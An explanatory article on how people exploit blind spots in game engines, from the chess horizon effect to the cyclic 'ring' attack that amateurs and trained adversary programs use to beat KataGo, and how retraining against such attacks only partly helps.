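# How human players exploit the blind spots of game AI, and why the exploits succeed only partly

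## How game programs choose moves, and what a blind spot is

Computer programs now play chess, Go, shogi and many other games better than any person. But a few people have beaten programs much stronger than themselves by steering the game into a kind of position that the program repeatedly misjudges. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) describes how the amateur Go player Kellin Pelrine beat KataGo, a program stronger than any professional, in 2022. He surrounded and captured a ring of stones that KataGo had scored as safe. Programs that play to win are called engines, or bots in online play and video games. Their weaknesses come from how they choose their moves.

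### The rules of Go

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. Stones don't move once placed. The empty points next to a stone along the lines are its liberties. A lone stone has four liberties in the middle of the board, three at the edge and two in the corner. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group and share their liberties. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board, however large it is.

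A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, is alive, meaning that the opponent cannot capture it. The opponent can fill an eye only if that move takes the group's last liberty, which is impossible while the other eye is open. A surrounded group with no room for two eyes usually dies, though it may survive by capturing some of the stones around it first. Players count both sides' liberties to work out which will be captured first.

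The game ends when both players pass in a row. Players score one point for each point on the board that they occupy or surround, and White, who moves second, gets a bonus, typically 7.5 points. To even out a difference in strength, the weaker player takes Black and starts with handicap stones already on the board. A professional with nine stones would win virtually every game against any opponent, human or machine, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022), but Pelrine gave KataGo nine stones and still won.

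### Engines that search to a limited depth

A game engine typically has two parts. Its search examines possible future moves, and its evaluation scores a position to estimate who is winning. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces this pairing to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing and finds it again in Deep Blue, the chess machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

In the older design, the engine looks at each of its own moves, each reply, each answer to that reply, and so on down to some limit. It evaluates the positions at that limit and works backwards, assuming each side picks its best move. Suppose move A allows two replies, which lead to scores of +2 and −5, while the replies to move B lead to 0 and +1. The opponent would answer A with the reply worth −5, so A is worth −5, B is worth 0, and the engine plays B. Alpha-beta search gets the same answer with less work. Once it has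 a value of 0 for B, it can reject A as soon as it finds the −5, without examining A's remaining replies.

For decades programmers wrote the evaluation by hand. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how Stockfish, the champion chess engine of 2016, scored a position by adding up a long list of weighted features, such as material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety. Stockfish evaluated about 70 million positions a second.

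Even at that speed, the search has to stop somewhere, and the score leaves out anything that happens later. Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and former world champion of correspondence chess, called the resulting errors the horizon effect. *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (Berliner, 1973) introduced the name, and his thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (Berliner, 1974), contains the standard example.

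White cannot save its bishop. Wherever the bishop retreats, a black pawn will advance, trap it and then take it. The engine searches three half-moves deep (White, Black, White) and then plays out any remaining captures so that it doesn't stop in the middle of an exchange. In this example, a pawn is worth 1, a bishop or knight 3 and a rook 5, and any pawn White might win in return for the bishop is ignored.

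| White's options | What falls within the search | Score at the limit | Score once the bishop is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retreat the bishop at once | Black's pawn traps the bishop, and the capture follows | −3 | −3 |
| First push a pawn that Black must take | Black takes the pawn, the bishop retreats, the search stops | −1 | −4 |
| A turn later, also give up a rook for a black bishop | Black recaptures, White's bishop retreats, the search stops | −3 | −6 |

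The engine pushes the pawn, because −1 is better than −3. A turn later it still can't save the bishop, and retreating now scores −4, so it gives up the rook, which scores −3. The engine adds up the scores correctly, but each sacrifice delays the bishop's loss until just after the search ends. The extra check on captures skips the black pawn move that traps the bishop, because that move captures nothing. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row, turning a winning position into a hopeless one.

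The same limit can also make an engine take an advantage early and in a poorer form, because the better version lies beyond its horizon. Searching two half-moves deeper reveals threats that take one more move to carry out but still misses those that take two more, so Berliner did not accept deeper search as a cure.

People learned to exploit this. In *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, first published in German in 1983, Friedel (2020) shows how to save a lost endgame against the CC Sensory 9, a popular chess computer of the time. If White takes a trapped knight, Black's king and pawns win easily, so Friedel moved his king away from the knight instead. The computer now had a winning king move, but its search showed that it would lose the knight right afterwards. To postpone that loss, it gave away one pawn and, two moves later, the other. Without the pawns, Black could no longer win. The trick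 worked on the machine's lower levels, and faster hardware has long since removed this particular weakness. A browser engine given a thousandth of a second per move avoids a similar trap from the same article.

### Engines that learn from self-play

AlphaZero, which DeepMind built in 2017, uses a neural network instead of a hand-written evaluation. The network takes in the position and returns a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the final result. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero examined only about 80,000 chess positions a second, roughly a thousandth of Stockfish's rate, yet did not lose a game in their 100-game match. It concentrated its search on the moves that the network rated as promising.

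KataGo, a free Go engine by David Wu, follows the same plan. Its search, Monte Carlo tree search, builds up a tree of future positions one at a time. Each pass starts from the position on the board and goes down the tree, choosing at every step the move c with the highest value of a formula that Wu (2019) gives in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*:

$$V(c) + 1.1 \cdot P(c) \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + N(c)}$$

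V(c) is the average evaluation of the positions examined so far after that move, P(c) is the network's probability for it, N(c) counts the passes through it, and N counts the passes through all the available moves. The first term favours moves that have done well, and the second favours likely moves that the search has explored little. When the search ends, the engine generally plays the move with the most passes. Go players measure the amount of search in visits, the number of positions that the engine examines per move.

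The network learns from self-play, in which the engine plays games against copies of itself. The engine starts with random moves. After each game, training shifts the network's estimates towards the actual result, and its move probabilities towards the moves that the search preferred. A better network improves the search, which then supplies better training examples. Wu's main run in 2019 took 19 days and produced 4.2 million games, from which training drew about 241 million samples.

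Go has something like 10^172 possible positions, far too many for a network to see in training, so it applies what it has learned to positions that look similar. It is less reliable in positions unlike any in its training games. Both players in self-play share one network, so if it gives low ratings to the moves that lead to some odd formation, neither side plays them, and if it misjudges the formation, neither side exploits the other's mistake in building it. The error then loses no games, and training does not correct it. Wu mixed random noise into the move probabilities to make the games more varied, which helps with single surprising moves but much less with a plan that needs twenty peculiar moves in a row. As Wang and colleagues point out, errors that are easy to exploit also tend to disappear during training, so the ones that remain are apt to look strange.

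KataGo's developers knew about this early on. *Updates and a New Run*, a post about the project from Wu's employer, Jane Street, listed large-scale fights and certain unusual shapes as known weaknesses of otherwise superhuman Go engines, and gave too little exploration as the suspected cause. It also reported an informal test on Problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713. The problem is reputed to be the hardest Go problem ever composed, and engines had failed on it almost completely. The team trained KataGo for another week, starting about 70 percent of its games from positions in the problem, without giving it the right moves. By the end, it had found most of the surprising tactics that human analysts had discovered and proposed a few new moves. This was a single run without a control, but it suggests that the design could represent the problem and that KataGo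 had lacked training on it. The post left open whether a general remedy existed or whether each problem would need its own week of training.

### Why more visits may not help

Search tests the network's judgement by looking ahead, but it can fail to make up for gaps in training because the formula sends few visits to moves the network underrates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one of the engine's groups is in danger but the network rates it as safe. The network gives a probability of 0.9 to an ordinary move elsewhere and 0.001 to the move that would rescue the group. On a scale where 1 is a certain win, its ratings average 0.98 for positions after the ordinary move and 0.95 for positions after the rescue, because defending a group that is already safe would waste a turn. Out of a million visits, the formula sends about 35 through the rescuing move.

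The other visits could still expose the danger if they followed the attack all the way to the capture, but most stop earlier. Wherever they stop, the network returns the same wrong number, so the average hardly changes.

In the games that Wang and colleagues studied, KataGo's estimate of its own winning chances typically stayed above 99 percent for most of the game and collapsed only shortly before its stones were captured, often a single move before. Their attacking program won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, enough to outplay any human. With ten million visits per move, which would take more than an hour on good consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72 percent of 50 games. So extra search helps, but slowly, and few users could spare the computing time.

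Less formal reports describe the same thing in ordinary analysis, where nobody was attacking the engine. KataGo Opening Books' *8x8 Highlights and Discoveries*, a guide to play on a small board, warns that in some sharp lines even millions of search passes may leave the evaluation wrong. On the forum Life in 19x19, a user called sunshower posted a position in which a KataGo network still proposed a losing move after more than 500,000 passes. The outcome depended on a ladder, a zigzag chase across the board that human beginners learn to read. An older network from the same project handled the position correctly, so further training may occasionally create a blind spot as well as remove one.

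### Telling a blind spot from other weaknesses

Every engine makes ordinary mistakes, in which it misjudges one fight in one game but would have found the right answer with a few thousand more visits or a slightly different order of moves. The opponent benefits from the error but could not have planned on it.

A blind spot is a class of positions that the engine repeatedly misjudges and that an opponent can bring about on purpose. An exploit is a plan that someone chooses because of a known blind spot, not because it is good play against a sound opponent. Friedel's king move is an exploit because it does nothing to save the game against a competent human.

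A software fault is a defect in a program's code rather than in its judgement of positions. For example, an engine's clock routine might let it run out of time in long games, and a programmer could repair that without changing how the engine evaluates positions. Some cases are harder to classify. Before they found the attack on rings of stones, Wang and colleagues trained a program that beat KataGo, playing without search, in 99.9 percent of games by getting it to pass too early. KataGo had far more territory by human standards, but the computer rules in force did not remove a few doomed enemy stones from that territory, so KataGo got no points for it. After a hand-coded ban on premature passing was added, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games. Although the repair was like that for a software fault, it makes more sense to call the weakness a blind spot, because the code had run as its author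 intended, under rules that featured heavily in KataGo's training, and the bad pass came from the network.

Style weaknesses are broader and less precisely defined than blind spots. An engine with a short horizon handles slow plans worse than sudden tactics, whatever the position, so a human can improve their odds by keeping the game slow. They still have to outplay the engine over the rest of the game, whereas an exploit aimed at a true blind spot can provide most of what the human needs to win.

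### Equilibrium strategies

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an engine without blind spots would play an equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can beat on average. In rock-paper-scissors, this means choosing each of the three moves at random a third of the time, so that any reply wins, loses and ties equally often. If a bot instead plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper wins 50 percent of the rounds and loses 25 percent, for an average profit of a quarter of a point per round.

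Always playing paper is a bad strategy in general, since anyone who notices will switch to scissors. An exploiter can therefore be a weak player. Wang and colleagues found the same circular pattern in Go, where their attacking program beat KataGo, which beats human professionals, but lost to human amateurs. The equilibrium player only breaks even against an opponent who always plays rock, because it never changes its mix to exploit a mistake.

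In theory, idealized forms of self-play converge on an equilibrium. Real training runs on games the size of Go stop far short of that, and nobody can calculate how far. An engine's exploitability measures this gap. It is the amount that the best possible opponent could gain against the engine beyond what perfect play on both sides would give. A successful attack establishes only a minimum for that amount, and an engine that no one has yet exploited may still be exploitable.

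## Go: how an amateur beat top programs by capturing a ring of stones

Engine developers had seen Go programs misjudge rings of stones before anyone used this to beat KataGo. In RobertJasiek's forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, Wu dates the discovery to around 2020 or 2021. But large rings rarely appear in normal games, and nobody had shown that a player could create one on purpose. Wang and colleagues, who did not know of the weakness, trained a program to beat KataGo by any legal means and then looked at how it won.

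### Training a program against KataGo

Researchers use the term "adversary" for a program trained only to beat one particular engine. The adversary trained against KataGo could submit any position to KataGo's network and get back move probabilities and an evaluation, but it could not see the network's weights. Anyone who can run a copy of an engine has this much access. During games, the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. KataGo did not learn from the games, so a trick that worked once would keep working.

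Self-play training uses the moves of both sides, but the adversary played against KataGo and trained only on its own turns, since the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. In self-play, an engine's search also predicts the opponent's replies with the engine's own network, because the opponent is a copy of itself. The adversary's search instead sampled KataGo's replies from KataGo's own move probabilities, so it could tell whether KataGo was likely to fall into a trap that a sensible player would avoid. These predictions were accurate when KataGo played without search and rougher when it played with search.

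The adversary's network started from random values and was much smaller than KataGo's, with 6 blocks of layers instead of 40. It would have lost every game to KataGo at full strength and learned very little, so the team started it against an early, weak version and moved it to a later one each time it won more than half its games. Once the adversary had reached the strongest network of the time, the team raised KataGo's visits in steps, up to 131,072 per move, and required the adversary to win 75 percent of games before each increase. KataGo played with the ban on premature passing that had stopped the team's first adversary.

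The ring strategy appeared partway through training. Pelrine, the team's Go expert, looked at sample games from each stage. After about 220 million training steps, the adversary was getting KataGo to build one huge group with few liberties, surrounded by single stones that KataGo could have captured at any time. KataGo would often fill one of its own last two liberties to connect two groups, and then lose everything. This worked against KataGo without search but almost never when it searched with 4,096 visits. From about 270 million steps, most attacks used rings. The adversary started to win consistently against KataGo with search only near 500 million steps, apparently because it had learned to make the capture certain several moves in advance.

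Training the final version took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100, a graphics chip for data centres. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo's training took at least 15,881 days on the same chip, so the attack used about 14 percent as much computing. It trained on only about a million games, compared with KataGo's 57 million, but the later games needed a lot of computing because KataGo searched so much in them. A version from about halfway through training, which had used 7.6 percent as much computing as KataGo, already won 94 percent of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

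The final adversary used 600 visits per move throughout these tests:

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

These games were against KataGo without the ban on passing. With the ban, the adversary won 95.7 percent of 1,052 games at 4,096 visits, so its success did not depend on a side effect of the ban. The last two rows are less precise. Winning 36 of 50 games is compatible with a true win rate between about 58 and 84 percent, but even 84 percent is well below 97.3.

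The team estimates that KataGo overtakes the best human players at about 128 visits per move. That figure is based on a long chain of comparisons between programs and could be some way off, but 4,096 visits leaves a wide margin for error. The team also tested KataGo on five positions from games it had lost at a million visits, each the last position in which it could still have won. With a billion visits, it chose a losing move in all five.

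### The attack as a person plays it

In the cyclic attack, the engine's stones form a ring around some of the attacker's stones, and the attacker then surrounds the ring and captures it. Here is a miniature version, in which X is Black, the attacker, and O is White, the engine:

```
.  X  X  X  X  X  .
X  O  O  O  O  O  X
X  O  X  X  X  O  X
X  O  X  a  X  O  X
X  O  X  X  X  O  X
X  O  O  O  O  O  X
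.  X  X  b  X  X  .
```

The white ring has one liberty left, at b. If it is Black's turn, Black plays there and takes all 16 white stones, even though the eight black stones in the middle look captured. If it is White's turn, White can play at a, capture those eight stones and save the ring. Real rings are larger and looser, and the attacker needs many more moves to capture one before the stones inside it are taken.

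Pelrine learned the method from records of the adversary's games and played without computer help. Wang and colleagues published key positions from one of his games, in which he played Black against JBXKata005, a bot on the online Go server KGS.

The attacker needs an inner group of stones for the engine to surround. The adversary usually makes a square of four stones in one quarter of the board, which a human would consider dead. By move 41, Pelrine had set up the frame of the future ring towards the lower right.

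The engine has to build the ring itself. Surrounding a weak enemy group is often good play, so the attacker can steer the game until completing the ring is a natural move for the engine. In another published game, against KataGo with 100,000 visits, Pelrine reached a position at move 95 where KataGo's best move was to fill the gap in the ring.

By move 133, Pelrine had loosely encircled the white ring, leaving gaps between the surrounding stones. An encirclement like this would rarely hold against a strong human, who would push through a gap or capture part of it. The attacker sometimes has to take a risk to encircle the ring at all. Against Leela Zero, another open-source engine, Pelrine passed up a safe connecting move to attempt the encirclement. The attempt succeeded, but at move 156 Leela Zero could still have survived by capturing one of the surrounding groups.

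**Playing elsewhere.** Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* describes the attacker distracting the bot with moves in other parts of the board. The attacker also needs these moves to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. The adversary tends to play near the edges and leave the centre to KataGo. Pelrine suspects this helps later, because KataGo becomes so strong in the centre that it often doesn't respond to moves there.

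At move 189, the bot could no longer save its ring of white stones, though the ring still had several liberties. The bot played on, lost the ring at move 237 and resigned.

KataGo's estimate of its winning chances gives little warning of the capture. *Game analysis*, from FAR AI, the research organisation behind the project, follows these estimates through games against the adversary. In one game, KataGo put its chances above 90 percent within the first ten moves, and it could have saved its ring until move 189, when the adversary made the capture certain. Pelrine comments that someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found a saving move. KataGo's estimate usually collapses only just before the capture, long after KataGo could have prevented it, as the blog post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* points out.

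In another of the adversary's games, with KataGo at 4,096 visits, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning swung back and forth during a ko fight, in which the players compete over a point that both can keep recapturing. The estimate was 91 percent at move 248, less than 1 percent at move 250, more than 99 percent at move 254 and below 1 percent at move 266. At move 268 it was back at 99 percent, which suggested that KataGo was safe, but the adversary captured the ring five moves later, at move 273.

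The attack can also fail. Pelrine examined ten games that the adversary lost, and in each it had obtained a ring or was one stone short of one. In four, the adversary could have captured the ring at once or on its next turn but let KataGo escape, partly because its search sometimes modeled KataGo as a player that doesn't look ahead and would leave the ring undefended for another move. In the other six, KataGo captured some of the surrounding stones or connected the ring to another group, usually with moves that might have been only routine tidying up by a player far ahead. When the attack fails, the adversary has often given up most of the board. Four losses listed in FAR AI's *Cyclic attack* were by 127.5 to 282.5 points.

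### Pelrine's results

Pelrine is a 6-dan amateur, one step below the top amateur rank. Amateur Go ranks run from about 30 kyu for a beginner down to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan up to 7 dan. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* compares him to an international master in chess, the title below grandmaster. He is a very good player, but he would have no realistic chance against these engines in a normal game.

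FAR AI's *Human games* and the paper report these results:

| Opponent | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| JBXKata005 | Even games on KGS | 14 wins, 1 loss |
| JBXKata005 | Bot given 3, 5 and 9 handicap stones | Pelrine won at every handicap |
| KataGo | 100,000 visits | Won the published game |
| Leela Zero | 100,000 visits | Won the published game |
| Leela Zero | 4,096 visits | 6 wins in 9 games |

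In his one loss to JBXKata005, the amateur captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. The bot had the same weakness in all 15 games, including the one it won.

The handicap games gave the bot much more room for error. With nine extra stones on the board, JBXKata005 surrounded Pelrine's inner group from the start, which made the first step harder. He had the group in place by move 38 and completed an encirclement by move 141. The encirclement had so many defects that the bot could easily have made its group safe or captured key stones, but it did neither and resigned at move 227.

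In the game it lost at 100,000 visits, KataGo used a new network that Wu had trained for a tournament. FAR AI expected this network to be at least as strong as the one the adversary had trained against. Single published games like this one and the Leela Zero game prove that a person can beat these engines at that level of search, but they don't give a success rate. The 15 games on KGS give a success rate, but only for one player against one bot.

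Many press reports confused these opponents. The *Financial Times* broke the story in February 2023, and the American Go Association's summary of it described the loser only as "a top-ranked AI system". Engadget and PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI in possibly the most complex board* then wrote that Pelrine had beaten KataGo in 14 of 15 games. RobertJasiek opened his thread by asking whether that was true. The opponent in those games was JBXKata005, a customized version of KataGo run by someone outside the research team. It was ranked 9 dan on KGS and was the strongest bot available there at the time. Calling it KataGo is understandable, but the 14 wins should not be read as the human equivalent of the adversary's 97.3 percent, which came against a particular network with exactly 4,096 visits per move, in games that the researchers ran themselves.

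In *Human Go Player Defeated Completely by AI*, Choi ranked Pelrine second among American amateurs, probably by misreading the *Financial Times*, which said he was one level below the top amateur rank. Choi also called Pelrine's win the first by a human over a Go program since Lee Sedol's in 2016, but other amateurs had already reported beating KataGo with the same attack.

### Other players and other engines

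A participant in RobertJasiek's thread pointed to a 5 kyu player on another Go server, about ten ranks below Pelrine, who had reported a successful attack two months earlier. According to Gleave and colleagues, many other enthusiasts later used the attack to beat strong bots, including the programs Sai and Fine Art. Wang and colleagues add ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero. These reports show that Pelrine was not a special case, but they do not count failed attempts, so they cannot be used to estimate how often an ordinary club player would win.

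Pelrine told the *Financial Times* that learning the method was "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult", as Engadget relayed. The adversary itself is weak in other respects. The team let the public play it on KGS for a month, and after more than 2,300 games it had a rank of around 17 kyu, roughly that of a novice. Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a novice himself, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. But the adversary could consult KataGo's network before every move to see how KataGo was likely to reply. A person playing unaided has to predict the replies from experience and read out the fight around the ring, where a 6-dan player's skill helps.

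The researchers also ran the adversary, without further training, against two other engines stronger than any human. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1 percent) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5 percent) against ELF OpenGo. Leela Zero was using up to 40,000 visits per move and ELF OpenGo 80,000. An earlier version of ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals.

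These rates are far below 97.3 percent, but an ordinary novice would win no games. In the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, one of the paper's authors calculated that a player who scored 3.5 percent against the world's top-ranked human would rank among the best 250 in the world. The adversary won its games with the cyclic attack, so both engines must share the weakness to some degree.

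The low rates are probably due more to the adversary than to the engines. Its search still predicted KataGo's replies, so it kept mispredicting the other engines' moves. Wu had tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo on positions by hand, and all three misjudged rings as badly as KataGo did. He acknowledged that the engines' different styles might make a ring easier or harder to bring about, but thought that the adversary's lack of training against them mattered more. Pelrine's 6 wins in 9 games against Leela Zero also suggest this, since a person can notice that an engine is not responding as KataGo would and adjust the plan. However, he faced it at a tenth of the visits, and nine games is a small sample.

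One of the paper's authors also cited a video in which Golaxy and Fine Art, two strong Chinese engines, misjudge prepared positions with rings. This is weaker evidence than a win, because an engine that misjudges such positions might rarely reach them in a full game.

Scientific American asked whether it still made sense to call such engines superhuman. Wu answered that they were "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

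### Why KataGo misjudged rings

Wu's explanation starts from KataGo's convolutional network, in which each layer combines information only from neighbouring points on the board. To judge a long group, the network must therefore pass information along it one stone at a time, over dozens of layers. Wu suspects that the network learned a simple way to count liberties, in which it adds each stone's own liberties to the count arriving from the west and passes the total east, and does the same in the other directions. This works along a line of stones because the counts arriving from the two sides cover different liberties and add up to the right total.

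Around a ring, the counts from the two directions cover the same liberties. In the diagram above, the white stone in the middle of the top row is eight steps in either direction from the ring's only liberty, b. After eight steps, b has been counted once from each side, for a total of 2. The counts keep going round, and the total reaches 4 after 24 steps and 6 after 40. A group that is one move from capture now appears to have plenty of liberties.

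To count correctly, the network would have to track which liberties it had already counted, which is harder to learn and would help it very little. Wu estimates that large rings that are not already safe for some other reason occur in fewer than 0.1 percent of games. In top professional play, one appears perhaps once every few years. The network handles small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, correctly because a few layers can cover the whole shape and such rings are common in training games.

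The best evidence for this account comes from Wu, who edited many positions that KataGo misjudged. The error went away when he broke the ring, even if the stones inside it remained just as surrounded. KataGo's network also predicts who will own each point at the end of the game, so he could see which groups it treated as alive. Of the changes he tried, only adding a connection that closed a loop produced the big mistake.

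Wang and colleagues looked inside the network by comparing its responses to pairs of almost identical positions. A small change, such as switching one stone's colour, left the ring complete in one position and broken in the other. The change barely affected the game, but two or three of the 256 channels in the network's 26th layer responded very differently across the whole board. Earlier layers showed no comparable difference, and the difference disappeared when the ring was broken in both positions. The same channels changed in a later KataGo network that had trained on ring positions. This ties the misjudgement to the ring itself, but the team cautioned that the 26th layer might only be where an error from earlier in the network shows up most clearly.

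None of this shows that KataGo double-counts liberties. RobertJasiek objected that Wu was guessing at the contents of a black box, and Wu agreed that his account was "not proven". He was still more than 70 percent confident that the network's design and the shortage of examples were the main reasons, even if he had some details wrong. KataGo's network also receives liberty counts computed by ordinary code, which its developers added because engines sometimes failed to detect that a very large group was about to be captured. Those counts did not prevent the mistake with rings. The network may therefore have more trouble predicting whether the group will survive the next twenty moves than counting its current liberties.

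Wu's explanation has two parts, too few training examples and the network's convolutional design, which are easier to test separately. If too few examples were the problem, adding some should help. After two months in which a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's training games had started from ring positions, Wu reported large changes in how the program judged many of those positions. The role of the convolutional design is less clear. FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go* describes a Go engine the team later trained using a vision transformer, a kind of network that does not have to pass information from neighbour to neighbour. That engine was still vulnerable to the cyclic attack. Convolution may make the error easier to learn, but an engine can evidently develop the same blind spot without it.

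## Go: what happened after KataGo was retrained against the attack

In December 2022, Wu changed KataGo's training so that 0.08 percent of its self-play games started from hand-written positions modelled on the adversary's attack. Go players online then found other arrangements of rings that KataGo misjudged. Wu added those too, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

In these games, two copies of KataGo start from a kind of position that ordinary self-play leaves out, with a ring already or nearly in place, and play to the end. If a ring that the network rated as safe then dies, training corrects the rating. The capture is also fairly near, so the search sometimes finds the move that makes or prevents it, and the network learns to propose that move.

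The old adversary's win rate fell sharply only after several hundred million more training steps. By December 2023, KataGo no longer lost to it. But the adversary was a fixed program that had learned its version of the attack against one network, so it could not adjust when that version stopped working against a later one.

An adaptive attack is one developed against an engine that already has a defence. Wang and colleagues made one by resuming the adversary's training against KataGo's May 2023 network, whose training had included ring positions for five months. The retrained adversary won 47 percent of its games when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

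### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues, whose group overlaps with the one that found the cyclic attack, tested three ways of protecting an engine. The first was KataGo's own retraining. The second was to train an engine and an adversary against each other in turn, for nine rounds. The third was to build an engine around a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network.

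The original adversary won no games against the retrained KataGo, at most a few percent against the engine from the nine rounds, and 2.5 percent against the transformer engine at 512 visits. The team then trained new adversaries with the same method. Some started from a ring-building adversary, and others from an early version that had not yet learned to build rings and might learn a different attack.

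| Engine attacked | What the new attack looked like | Win rate, by the engine's visits | Attack's training cost as a share of the engine's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | KataGo gives away two stones | 91% at 512 | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring around a nearly fixed inner shape | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Bigger, oblong ring | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
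| Nine-round engine | Ring around a very small group | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| Nine-round engine | Long ring, with many stones one move from capture | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
| Transformer engine | Ring on a crowded board | 78% at 65,536 | 467% |

The training figures include any earlier training that an adversary inherited. The team estimates that the December 2023 network is stronger than the best humans at 64 visits, so in every row the adversary beat an engine at or above top human level.

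### New rings against the retrained KataGo

Training the ring attack against the December 2023 network took the equivalent of another 1,098 days on one V100 chip. Over several months, the team kept replacing the adversary's training opponent with KataGo's newest network. With less search than in the table, the finished adversary won about 91 percent of its games, while the original adversary had won none.

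The adversary built almost the same shape inside the ring every time. Tseng and colleagues suspect that retraining had blocked most versions of the attack, leaving the adversary a narrower one that it had to repeat exactly. The adversary still either won or lost by a large margin. *Positional adversarial training*, a page of annotated games from the project, lists ten sample games at 65,536 visits. The adversary won three and lost the other seven by between 183.5 and 281.5 points.

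In February 2024, Wu added positions from this attack and from the one in which KataGo gives away stones to KataGo's training. By May, the ring adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65 percent to 3 percent. This repair took effect faster than the first.

The team then trained the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network against the May 2024 one. After another 293 V100 days, it was winning most of its games with a bigger ring. Its win rate was still rising when the team stopped, because games against an engine that searches so much had come to require a lot of compute. Such an attack could therefore probably exceed the 56 percent win rate at 65,536 visits.

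### The gift attack

The attack in the table's first row depends on superko, a rule that forbids any move that would recreate an earlier position of the whole board. It doesn't involve rings. The diagram shows the same three neighbouring points at four moments. The attacker's stones (X) surround the left and middle points, and the engine's stones (O) border the one on the right.

```
.  O  .    the engine has one stone here
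O  O  .    it adds a second stone
.  .  X    the attacker captures both
.  O  .    the engine wants to recapture
```

The last row is identical to the first, so if nothing else on the board has changed, superko bans the recapture. The attacker can now fill the middle point and keep the left one as an eye. If the surrounding group already had one eye, it now has two and is alive. The engine could have avoided this by connecting its stone to the others at the right-hand point.

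KataGo gained nothing from the second stone. Even if the rules had allowed the recapture, KataGo would only have been back where it started. Its network had trained under superko, and its input marks every move the rule forbids. The problem is probably that superko almost never decides a game. Similar shapes are common and usually harmless, so training did little to teach the network the exception.

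In one of the annotated games, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98 percent by move 24. It first offered the adversary two stones at move 206, when this did no damage, and repeated the offer several times. After move 263, the adversary had an eye elsewhere in the same group, so the next offer there would bring the group back to life. KataGo made that offer at move 344. It still seemed to be ahead, but it did the same thing on the left side at move 366 and lost.

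Search protects KataGo better against the gift attack than against the ring attack, because the damage appears within a few moves of the mistake. After Wu's February 2024 update, the gift adversary lost all 200 test games at 512 visits. Wu found that older networks misjudged the same positions, so retraining against rings had not created the weakness. It went unnoticed until an adversary's search for exploits started without the ring strategy.

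### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's retraining was light, and Wu had to keep the engine strong for ordinary users. Tseng and colleagues tested what would happen if defending against attacks took priority. They started with the undefended KataGo of 2022 and the original adversary. In each round, the engine trained until it stopped improving against the latest adversary, and then the adversary trained against the improved engine.

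About 18 percent of the engine's training games were against the adversary, compared with the few tenths of a percent of KataGo's training games that came from special positions. With 256 visits, the engine soon won more than 95 percent of its games against the previous round's adversary. It rarely reached 100 percent, even though the adversary plays terrible Go in every other respect.

The adversary then usually found another version of the ring. The versions differed mainly in the group inside the ring, but also in the ring's size and location and in the other stones on the board. A person would find them all about equally easy to stop, but the engine's defence against one didn't reliably work against the next. The last adversary still won 42 percent of its games at 65,536 visits.

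An engine trained against a series of related adversaries may learn to resist only that series. So the team also trained a new adversary, starting from a version of the original that had not yet discovered the ring attack and playing only against the final engine. It still found a ring attack. After 500 V100 days, it was winning more than 60 percent of its games at 256 visits, sooner than the original adversary had learned to exploit the undefended KataGo.

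The nine rounds of retraining helped somewhat at higher visits. The new adversary won only 4 percent of games at 4,096 visits and stopped improving, whereas the original adversary eventually beat the undefended engine at that level almost every time. *Beyond the Board*, a short summary of the project, reports that attacks on the defended engines took more computing than attacks on an undefended KataGo. That is fair for an engine that searches deeply, but the new adversary's early progress shows that it isn't true at every level of search.

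The defence also made KataGo weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits each, the undefended 2022 version won 66 percent of its games against the engine that came out of the nine rounds. The adversaries took 18 times as much computing as the engine did, so Tseng and colleagues see more efficient ways of generating attacks as one route to a better defence.

### Changing the network

The team used the transformer engine to test Wu's suspicion that convolution was part of the problem. They trained it from scratch on its own games, so it could not have picked up the weakness by imitating KataGo. It played at about the level of top humans with 32,768 visits per move and won two of three games against professionals.

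Most of the 467 percent in the table is compute used to train the original adversary, which was the starting point for the new one. The additional training took about 409 V100 days, less than the 563 used to train the engine itself. The engine misjudged rings even on 11×11 boards, where stones on opposite sides of a ring are never far apart.

Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play rather than convolution, though they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

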